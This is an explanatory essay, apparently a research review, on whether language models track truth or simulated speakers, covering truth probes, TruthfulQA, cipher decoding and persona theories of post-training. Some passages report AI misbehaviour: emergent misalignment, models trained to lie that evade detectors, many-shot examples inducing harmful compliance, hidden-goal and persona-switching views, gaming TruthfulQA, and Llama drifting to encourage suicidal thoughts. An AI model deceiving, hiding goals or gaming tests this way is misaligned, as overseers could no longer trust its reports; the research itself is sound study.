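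Later work has improved the handling of negation, and *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. It is less clear that one direction works in every setting. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes that detect whether a model has answered correctly on one kind of task fail to transfer to others. This does not contradict Marks and Tegmark, because judging whether a sentence is true is a different problem from judging whether one's own answer is right. But it limits what we can infer from a successful probe about how a network represents the world as a whole.

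### When Bob answers

To compare truth with output directly, researchers need a model that represents the right answer internally but reliably gives a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of questions. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a mistaken rule when it contained "Bob". For addition problems, Bob's answer was the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. For questions about whether a city was in the northern hemisphere, Bob's answer depended on whether it was in the eastern hemisphere.

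The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts containing "Alice". On these prompts, the correct answer and the model's upcoming output were the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. The two differed on Bob's prompts, where the probes usually still gave the correct answer.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's a probe recovered. They used a score called AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one:

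share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, probes trained on Alice's easiest questions were tested on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap.

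Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output instead. This fits Karvonen's hypothesis that a chess network adjusts its move to the player's skill in the final layers. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not simply follow the output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts, so the activations may have contained Bob's answer on those prompts too.

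Contrast-consistent search did worse, recovering 54% of the gap in the harder test. When the researchers trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered only 15%. One would expect this from Farquhar and colleagues' results, since mixing the speakers gives the method other prominent features to find.

These experiments are good evidence that a network can still represent the correct answer while writing a wrong one. They are weaker evidence that the probe tracks truth rather than opinion, because Alice was always right. A probe that tracked "what Alice would say" would have produced the same results. The network must have learned during pretraining where most of the cities are, so its answers drew on real knowledge, but the fine-tuning also taught it to treat that knowledge as Alice's view. An experiment in which Alice was wrong about some subjects and another character was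 right about them could show whether the probe tracks truth or Alice's opinion.

### Darwin and the aether

Bob's mistakes were arbitrary, but people's false beliefs usually belong to a larger view of the world. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models playing historical figures, whose errors are well documented. Ten of the 15 personas were real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The researchers ran most of the experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main ones on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

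For each persona, they wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the persona would probably have believed. One of the statements for Darwin was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a probe that tracks only truth should score them alike whichever persona is speaking.

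The researchers produced the personas in four ways:

- They described the character in the prompt.
- They put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the prompt, without naming the character.
- They fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice (persona fine-tuning).
- They used a longer procedure called character training. It starts from a written account of the character's outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trains the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

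They also tested models with emergent misalignment, which in this case came from training on bad medical advice.

The role-play itself worked. Llama gave answers in character to every question about its identity when the prompt described the persona, and to 98% after persona fine-tuning. To measure what happened inside, the researchers trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also borrowed two of the tests that Slocum and colleagues used for implanted facts. In one, the model had just made a false claim and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

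| Training | Change in truth score | What the change measures | Claim defended | Later answer fits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise for false claims the persona believed | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | Rise for those claims relative to matched false ones | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Rise for false claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible | 56% | 82% |

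Persona fine-tuning changed the model's statements far more than it changed the probe's readings. The model asserted beliefs of Darwin's time but usually withdrew them when challenged, often while still speaking in character. It defended 65% of statements that were both true and accepted in the persona's time, but only 0.5% of the matched falsehoods.

The three changes in truth score measure different things, so they are not strictly comparable. A fairer comparison used the same amount of training for both kinds of model, about 7,000 examples. Truth scores rose by 0.17 in a Llama model trained to speak as Ada Lovelace and by 0.44 in a misaligned one. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its claims, and the misaligned model defended 46%. Longer training therefore does not explain the larger effect of emergent misalignment.

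The figure for character training also depends heavily on the probe. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so the researchers retrained the probe on each new model. At a later layer, the retrained probe gave a rise of 0.20 and the original one gave 0.04. When they kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points for the new model, the rise was 0.39. The effect was positive in all three cases, and it remained when the researchers removed the direction that separates the persona's beliefs from the matched falsehoods. Character training therefore probably does move some false beliefs towards what the network represents as true, but the exact amount is unreliable.

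Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the network's worldview. The truth scores fit this explanation, since they rose most for historical denial and hardly at all for plain factual errors. The answers under challenge fit it less well, because the misaligned models also defended plain factual errors at high rates. This test therefore partly measures how readily a model stands by anything false it has said.

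### Why the aether lost less

Even the light forms of role-play had some effect on the probe's scores. Adopting a persona generally lowered the truth scores of both true and false statements, but the scores of false claims that the persona would have believed fell less than those of matched false claims. On Qwen, this difference was 3% to 9% of the distance between the average false statement and the average true one. On Llama, the difference was clear with the original probe, but after the researchers retrained the probe, persona fine-tuning no longer produced it at a late layer.

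The network seems to represent what Darwin would endorse separately from what is true. Another probe could tell the persona's beliefs from the matched falsehoods with 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). The simplest explanation, that the truth probe detects what the persona would say, is therefore unlikely to be complete.

Any mention of the past might also raise the probe's scores for old errors. On Llama, biographical facts about the wrong people had about three-quarters the effect of facts about the right person, and unrelated encyclopedia facts had more than a third. But those measurements came from a layer where the original probe performs at chance on text in chat format. On Qwen, where the probe classifies chat-format text almost perfectly, only facts about the right person had a positive effect.

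A more modest explanation is that the truth score depends slightly on how well a statement fits its context. The aether fits a conversation with Darwin better than an invented claim does, so adopting the persona could raise its score without changing how the network represents the physics. If so, scores should fall more for modern truths that the persona would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s, than for truths the persona accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind with prompts or persona fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence against the explanation because the two sets of truths did not cover the same topics.

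The partial effect means that the speaker affects the truth score, but much less than it affects the words. If a model represented only the beliefs of the author it is imitating, as Andreas holds, the score should change much more. The aether would move to the true side when Darwin speaks, and germ theory would move to the false side for someone who lived too early to accept it. Instead, the scores still mostly matched modern science when the network wrote as someone who didn't know it.

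The remaining variation still partly predicted behaviour. Among a given persona's false claims, the fine-tuned model defended about 7% of those with truth scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

### Truth, plausibility and common belief

Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences rule out that truth probes track only the probability of the words. It is harder to rule out that they track plausibility. After persona fine-tuning, the false claims that personas believed had an average truth score of 0.43 on Llama, but the training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started well above the average false statement in the probe's training data. Before any role-play, the matched falsehoods scored about the same as these claims, so the high starting point has little to do with what people once believed. A more likely reason is that the probe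 responds to plausibility, since "The aether transmits light waves" is a more sensible mistake than "Chicago is in Canada".

Common belief is even harder to separate from truth. The historical statements do not separate the two, because modern writers mostly describe the aether as a discarded theory. The network could mark the claim as false because physics contradicts it or because most of the training text does. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need statements on which popular opinion is wrong but the model has enough information to determine the correct answer.

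Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Their unsupervised probes did badly on Chinchilla with an ordinary prompt, but better when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who took questions literally and avoided common myths, or gave similar instructions without the professor. The facts were the same under each prompt, so the kind of answer the prompt called for affected how prominent the truth was in the activations. Probes trained with labels were less affected by such problems, but people had to supply the right answers, which brings back the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues described.

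Work on lie detection gives another reason for caution. *Did You Lie?* compares models prompted to lie with 13 reasoning models that had learned to lie in training, and whose written reasoning showed that they believed something else. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models that had learned to lie in training. Mallen's probes had worked despite trained-in errors, perhaps because the researchers fitted them to correct answers from the same fine-tuned model. According to Anthropic, such failures may also occur because researchers often train detectors on lies the model did not produce itself, so the detectors learn the wrong features.

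A better way to test whether a probe tracks truth or common belief would be to fit it to uncontroversial facts and then apply it to false claims such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", including some mistakes that most writers make and some that few make. The probe's scores should rise with the number of people who make a mistake if it tracks common belief, and should not depend on that number if it tracks truth.

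## Frequency in text against frequency in the world

Researchers can also test whether a model follows the world or the text by asking about cases where the two differ, which doesn't require reading its activations. People rarely write down some things that are nearly always true, and they often repeat things that are false. A model that answers correctly in these cases must be using more than the frequency of the words. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because it may be an accurate prediction of what a person would write.

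### Black sheep

Most sheep are white, and writers mention a sheep's colour mainly when it is unusual. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this problem reporting bias, the gap between how often something is true and how often people write that it is. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe".

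Let f(c) be the share of sheep that have colour c, and m(c) the chance that someone writing about such a sheep mentions its colour. The share of colour mentions that go to c is then

f(c) m(c) / Σ f(k) m(k)

where the sum covers all the colours. Suppose that 95% of sheep are white and 5% are black, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the white ones and 40% of the black ones. About 68% of the colour mentions will be "black". To get back to 5%, a reader has to know m, which is a fact about writers. A model of authors can therefore be necessary for learning about the world from text.

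As with the honest and inverting authors, the text alone does not show whether black sheep are common or just mentioned disproportionately often, because the mentions would look the same if 68% of sheep were black and writers mentioned every colour equally often. A reader needs other evidence, such as a farming manual that describes the common breeds.

A network that predicts "black" before "sheep" in a story is not making a mistake, since storytellers do write "black sheep". A fair test has to use a question that people would normally answer with the animal's usual colour.

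### Green bananas

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured how often colour words come before the names of objects in large text collections. Writers mentioned colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. The paper then used people's judgments of the colours of 521 objects to test whether language models inherit this bias.

In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) report that the models did about as well as simple word counts. For example, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books, and the model RoBERTa ranked "green" first as the colour of most bananas. They also cite a 2020 study in which Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that language models overestimated rare events and actions.

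All these models were small, and the bias shrank when Liu and colleagues tested larger ones. The table shows how often each method picked an object's most typical colour. The PaLM models were given five solved examples first.

| Method | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from books | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 36% | 40% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 44% | 53% |
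| PaLM, 62 billion | 58% | 73% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 65% | 81% |

If networks stored only which words appear next to each other, they should keep answering "green" however large they were. PaLM's results are evidence against this. But Liu and colleagues point out that longer passages may state the usual colour, and that a network may have learned that people use "most" when they describe the usual case. The benchmark also takes its correct answers from people's judgments, so a network that represented only what people believe about bananas would score as well as one that represented bananas themselves.

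Some of the failures came from the prompt. The largest PaLM model gave the right colour for 43% of all the objects without any examples, and for 64% with one solved example. One example cannot supply the colours of hundreds of other objects, so the model already had much of the information it had failed to give.

### What captions leave out

Image captions leave out even more. People who caption a photograph seldom say how many things it shows, which is on the left, what is absent, or what happened just before. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of images and text from the web, describe a spatial relation that the image confirms. The figure is 1.7% for counts, 0.1% for negation and 0.2% for order in time.

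They tested OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on such captions. These models score how well a caption fits an image rather than predicting the next word. The five standard versions chose the right spatial caption 26% to 31% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Across 32 models that varied in size and amount of training, more computing power did not improve spatial or temporal answers. It barely helped with negation and improved counting only slowly.

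On negation, the models had to choose among four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". They scored about 12%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. In the three wrong captions, the word after "not" correctly describes the car, so a model that ignores "not" will prefer them.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot remove the bias. Their evidence supports this for OpenCLIP, but other kinds of model did far better on the same tests. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored 98% on spatial relations, 97% on time, 88% on counting and 65% on negation. OpenAI keeps o1's training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had better captions or learned more from similar ones.

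Scale may have helped more with bananas because one sentence about their usual colour applies to nearly all of them. A model can't learn from a general sentence whether the mug in a particular photograph is to the left of the plate. Kamath and colleagues add that a scene "before a game" looks very different from one "before an exam", so learning one example of "before" helps little with the next.

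They also showed that the omissions come from how writers understand their task. They asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard captioning project, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 described order in time. When the instructions asked for such information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Models trained on the two sets of captions would therefore get different evidence about the same scenes.

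### Broomsticks and mops

Reporting bias leaves true things out of text, but people also write a lot that is false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark that tests whether models repeat these falsehoods. Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons for false answers. GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812, instead of 152,643, because it had not learned multiplication well enough. But when it answered that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it repeated something people often write, which Lin and colleagues call an imitative falsehood. Better prediction should make errors of the first kind rarer and imitative falsehoods more common.

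Their 817 questions concern popular misconceptions, superstitions, conspiracy theories and similar subjects. One person who answered a sample of them gave true answers 94% of the time. In 2021, larger language models generally did worse than smaller ones:

| GPT-3 version | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37% | 73% | 14% |
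| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |

The last column makes the decline less striking. Lin and colleagues scored an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so irrelevant remarks and "I have no comment" also qualified. For example, the smallest model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. Much of the drop in true answers occurred because larger models answered the question more often.

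The selection of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because the researchers discarded questions it consistently answered correctly when compiling just over half of the benchmark. However, larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which played no part in the selection.

The best evidence for imitation comes from control questions, which Lin and colleagues made by changing one to three words in the original questions. The largest GPT-3 wrote that broomsticks can be used for flying, but that mops can be used to clean floors. It made the common mistake of writing that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly wrote that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on these controls, so the form of the questions does not explain the errors.

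A network with only surface statistics should repeat popular falsehoods. A network with only an author model should also repeat them if it models the writer as ordinary. A network that also represents the facts would still repeat them when predicting a superstitious writer's text.

### Professor Smith and the conspiracy theorist

Changing the author that a prompt implies can show whether the model lacks the facts. Lin and colleagues gave the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 the same questions after several openings. The default opening was a list of ordinary trivia questions with correct answers. Another introduced the careful Professor Smith, whom Farquhar and colleagues also used, and included instructions to decline to comment unless completely certain. A third gave sample answers by a conspiracy theorist.

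| Opening of the prompt | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 20% | 98% | 18% |
| Blog post | 36% | 87% | 24% |
| Professor Smith | 58% | 63% | 21% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 13% | 98% | 11% |

When the prompt implied a conspiracy theorist, the model wrote that the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, autism and brain tumours, among other things. When the prompt introduced Professor Smith, it wrote that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems. The same weights produced both answers, so the information needed for the true answer was available, and the false one reflected the choice of speaker.

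Most of the professor's gain, to 58%, came from declining to answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only three percentage points, from 18%, while informative false answers fell from 79% to 42%. But the model did not decline at random, which would have cut the share of true and informative answers to about 12%. The network must have had some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong, although recognizing the typical wording of a superstition might have been enough.

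If a model gives a false answer after every opening, it may lack the fact, or the researchers may not have found an opening that suggests a speaker who would state it. Correct answers leave the same doubt as the example of the bird scientist and the conspiracy theorist, because a network that models only authors could also switch between the two accounts of aspartame.

### How TruthfulQA lost its value

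The finding that larger models are less truthful is out of date. A later version of the TruthfulQA paper reported that scores rose again among the largest models in some newer families. One was Gopher, whose developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily towards high-quality, scientific sources. Another was a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this training, Anthropic's model became less truthful as its size increased, as earlier models had. This suggests that the decline depended at least partly on which speaker the model imitated.

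*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reported that by 2025 the models scoring highest on TruthfulQA were often the most capable ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. High scores had also become harder to interpret, because Alex Turner showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a simple decision tree could theoretically get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues then released a version with two choices per question.

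The new version has a similar weakness. *Judging by the cover* describes a simple classifier that helps tell the new version's true answers from its false ones, again without the questions. The classifier uses six features of the text, including the number of words and negations and the amount of hedging. A model could raise its score by learning that true answers tend to sound cautious.

### A bridge of their owl

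In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and the reader moves each one back, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The most popular version online, rot-13, uses 13 places. Anyone who can apply the rule to one sentence can apply it to any other, including nonsense. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would still decode probable sentences better than improbable ones.

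"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on three kinds of sentence. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" came from a news site. "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" has the same structure but unlikely words. "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" shuffles the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly from a simple cipher, and 13% of the shuffled ones. It reversed the word order correctly for 97% of probable sentences and 53% of improbable ones, and translated 83% and 28% correctly from Pig Latin.

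McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a decoded sentence fits the coded letters. If a network had mastered the cipher, this factor would be zero for every sentence but one, and P(output), the probability of the sentence in ordinary text, would not matter. But when a network has learned the cipher imperfectly, several sentences remain possible, so P(output) matters.

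For example, the researchers encoded a sentence that ended in "a bridge of their owl". If a network's knowledge of the cipher makes "owl" fit the letters 20 times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end such a sentence, the network should favour "own" by 50 to 1. GPT-4 decoded the word as "own". Across such sentences with one odd word, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the more ordinary word more often than the correct one.

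GPT-4 used the coded letters, so it was not relying only on the statistics of ordinary sentences. But it decoded some sentences better than others, so it was not simply applying the rule either. The choice of speaker could explain some of its errors, because a helpful person might take "owl" for a typing mistake and correct it. It is a poor explanation for others, such as when GPT-4, given a rare shift of ten places, decoded a sentence about a university professor as the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, probably because it had not learned the cipher well enough. A prompt describing someone who copies every letter exactly, however strange the result, should reduce the first kind of error much more than the second.

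OpenAI trained o1 to reason in writing before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version and found the same pattern, though with higher accuracy. The model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable ones. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

Earlier models had also done much worse on rare versions of a task, such as forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1 nearly closed this gap, scoring 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on the unusual ones. The gap returned on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for such models, so higher scores from newer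 models would not by themselves refute that claim.

Later tests mostly measure how well models decode. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded at most 36% of natural-language messages exactly right with the rare shift of 12. *CipherBank* (2025) used harder ciphers and reports that all the models it tested often got names wrong. Models that rely on context would be expected to make this mistake, since context rarely determines a name, but the benchmark was not designed to test that explanation.

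One of GPT-4o's mistakes resembles the error with the owl. Given the meaningless text "udnler coptzh" and a shift of three, it should have written "rakibo zlmqwe". It got the second word right but wrote "ranker" for the first.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure such preferences separately from decoding skill. Its prompts contain random letters, which fit all 26 shifts equally well. If a model consistently favours one shift, the preference cannot come from evidence in the message.

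## How training as an assistant changes the simulated speaker

A base model answers carefully only when the prompt includes a Professor Smith, while a chat assistant does so by default. Post-training can be understood as a permanent version of the professor's prompt. Developers could make a rough assistant without post-training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant. When a base model was given this prompt, its most probable continuation was another helpful reply, although the model was still only predicting text.

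### Imitation and preference

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture over speakers:

P(u | c) = Σ P(z | c) P(u | c, z)

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the speaker's state, including their beliefs, emotions and goals. Imitating example dialogues mainly changes the first factor, the speaker the network expects. In the Canberra example, 70% of authors were careful, and the network gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.806. If training on careful answers raised their share to 99%, the probability would become

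0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.974

The answer improves even though the network has learned nothing new about Australia.

Preference training works differently. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, give the distribution that its usual objective aims for:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π₀ is the model before this stage, r is the reward for response y to prompt x, β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward multiplies the weight of "Canberra" by seven compared with every other answer. Its probability then rises from 0.806 to 0.967. Part of the rise comes from a change of speaker, since the probability of a careful author goes from 70% to 83%. But the reward also changes what each speaker writes, and the careless author now names Canberra 82% of the time instead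 of 40%. Preference training can therefore produce a speaker unlike anyone in the training text. The formula also has no term for which city is the capital, so if raters preferred "Sydney", it would favour "Sydney".

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues treat post-training as evidence about a character. In their account, pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each training example raises the probability of the versions that would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can narrow it further. For example, they argue that a long prompt full of examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests can make a model obey the next one because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys every request.

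The theory allows post-training to teach new skills. For example, nobody in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the network has to learn the format and also that the Assistant knows it.

Much of the evidence concerns what models learn from narrow training. For example, models trained on insecure code can become malicious. This does not happen when the user prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, which fits the theory, because the same code then suggests an obedient speaker. Models can also learn a behavior from descriptions instead of examples. Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

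Some odd behaviour is also easier to explain by characters in the training text than by anything developers rewarded. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal for dangerous AI systems in stories.

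Minder and colleagues tested the idea by inserting short first-person reflections, written to express a set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They then gave all their models the same post-training. In the larger of two experiments, models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than models trained on them only near the end. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the persona in the reflections. This is good evidence that the Assistant inherits traits from pretraining. However, the same marker introduced both the reflections and the Assistant's replies in post-training, so the network could have used the marker, as well as the persona's character, to connect the two.

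The theory is hard to refute because it can attribute inhuman behaviour to a poor performance of the Assistant. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, but then answered no and then yes. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining two conflicting expectations about the Assistant. They compare such mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong or may not know the boiling point, and neither case counts against the theory. A false statement by the Assistant, like one by a base model, therefore doesn't show whether the network lacks the information or is simulating a speaker who is wrong.

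### Goals beyond the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. They describe several possibilities:

- On the operating-system view, the simulator view still holds after post-training, and only the characters have goals.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.
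- On the router view, a simple mechanism learned in post-training chooses between personas, and its choices can serve a goal that none of them has.
- On the actor view, a second humanlike persona plays the Assistant and may distort the part.
- On the narrative view, the network simulates a whole story, which could be one in which a helpful AI is later corrupted.

The router view makes it harder to infer a model's knowledge from its speaker. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest, so a search for signs of lying might find nothing, even though the network contains the Olympic results.

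One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. A user's message said that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the model got, and stopped just before the result. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. Because a fair coin lands heads half the time, post-training made the model's prediction less accurate as a description of the world.

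This is evidence against the view that a post-trained model simply predicts text with one character filled in. It does not show that the network has goals of its own, because other simulated speakers may have picked up the Assistant's traits, or the network may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would want.

### An axis for the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters in three post-trained models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

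The first direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The order of the roles along it was almost identical in the three models (correlations above 0.92). The default Assistant was near one end of this direction but closer to the middle of the other directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activations for the Assistant and those for all the roles.

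When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the Assistant's end of the axis, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, and stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Conversations could cause a similar change. Coding and practical questions kept the models near the Assistant's end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 drifted away from the Assistant's end until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping activations within their normal range on the axis reduced such responses without reducing the models' abilities. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

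The base version of Gemma 2 had nearly the same main directions, as the persona selection model would predict. But Lu and colleagues found them by having the base model read the post-trained model's answers. This shows that the base model could distinguish the characters in those answers, but not that it would have written them. Their experiments pushing base models along the axis are more direct. Pushing the models this way made them favour helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, over spiritual ones.

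### From simulation to enaction

On the simulator view, the network predicts the Assistant as it would predict any other speaker. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that post-training changes this. During pretraining, a network's outputs never become its inputs, so it has no reason to represent their consequences. When it runs as an assistant, every word it writes becomes part of its input. Post-training also typically adjusts only how the network produces the Assistant's words, and often selects those words by how well they work instead of how probable they are. G. and Lindsey think a model may come to treat these words as its own actions. They call this enaction.

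Their main measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

The post-trained Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, equivalent to a choice between two tokens where one has a probability of about 99.7%. On ordinary web text without chat formatting, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to an even choice among five or six tokens.

To test whether chat replies are just easier to predict than web pages, G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Every model was more certain when it read its own answers than when it read the others'. The base version of Llama showed almost no gap between the same texts, but that alone proves little because it had written none of them. However, the base version of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, showed no gap even with text it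 had generated itself.

Checkpoints of OLMo-3 from successive stages of post-training show when the effect began:

| Stage | Greater certainty on the model's own text |
|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially absent |
| Imitation of example dialogues | Only when the text appears as the Assistant's reply |
| Preference training | Also in a user's message and without chat formatting |
| RLVR | Wider gap in all three formats |

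The effect was also absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

Further experiments suggest that the model predicts what it is going to do. When asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, the post-trained Llama chose from fewer foods than the base model, and it did the same with sports, inventions and five other subjects. G. and Lindsey then started the model's answer with "Haggis is". The post-trained model was less certain about the rest of this answer than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis, while the base model was more certain. Starting the answer with haggis should make a model less certain if it had already planned to write about pizza, but more certain if it had no plan, because the opening rules out other foods.

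Llama could also often report that someone else had begun its answer. It stopped doing so when the researchers replaced its stored activations for the open question with those for the haggis question. Its reports therefore seem to depend on comparing the answer with a plan it formed while reading the question.

The argument that the model treats its words as actions is less secure. Imitation and preference training were enough to produce the effect, although both stages train the model on fixed texts, not on the results of its own replies. G. and Lindsey offer a simpler possible explanation. Post-training makes the model more confident about Assistant replies, and, as in the base model, unsurprising words make it more confident about the words that follow. Confidence could build up this way without the model representing the text as its own. When the researchers changed the activations that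 track how surprising the last word was, the model's certainty changed as expected. But these activations did not explain its reports about who had begun an answer, which used a separate mechanism.

The default Assistant also has a special role in how the model recognizes text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), the post-trained Llama judged whether it had written one-sentence news summaries. As the Assistant, it gave its own summaries an 85% to 88% probability of being its own, but it gave similar probabilities to summaries by its base model. It nearly always said it had not written famous texts it had memorized, although it could predict them with great certainty. When it played a distinctive character, such as a pirate or Shakespeare, the best predictor of its answers was how much more certain it was about the text in that role than as the Assistant. This supports part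 of the persona selection model, since the other characters are still available, but the network seems to use the Assistant as the baseline for them.

None of these experiments shows that post-training gives a model more knowledge of the world. Entropy does not depend on whether an answer is true, so a model that is certain to name Sydney as Australia's capital scores the same as one that is certain to name Canberra. A model can therefore predict its own answer perfectly even when the answer is false.

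### Recognizing AI-written text

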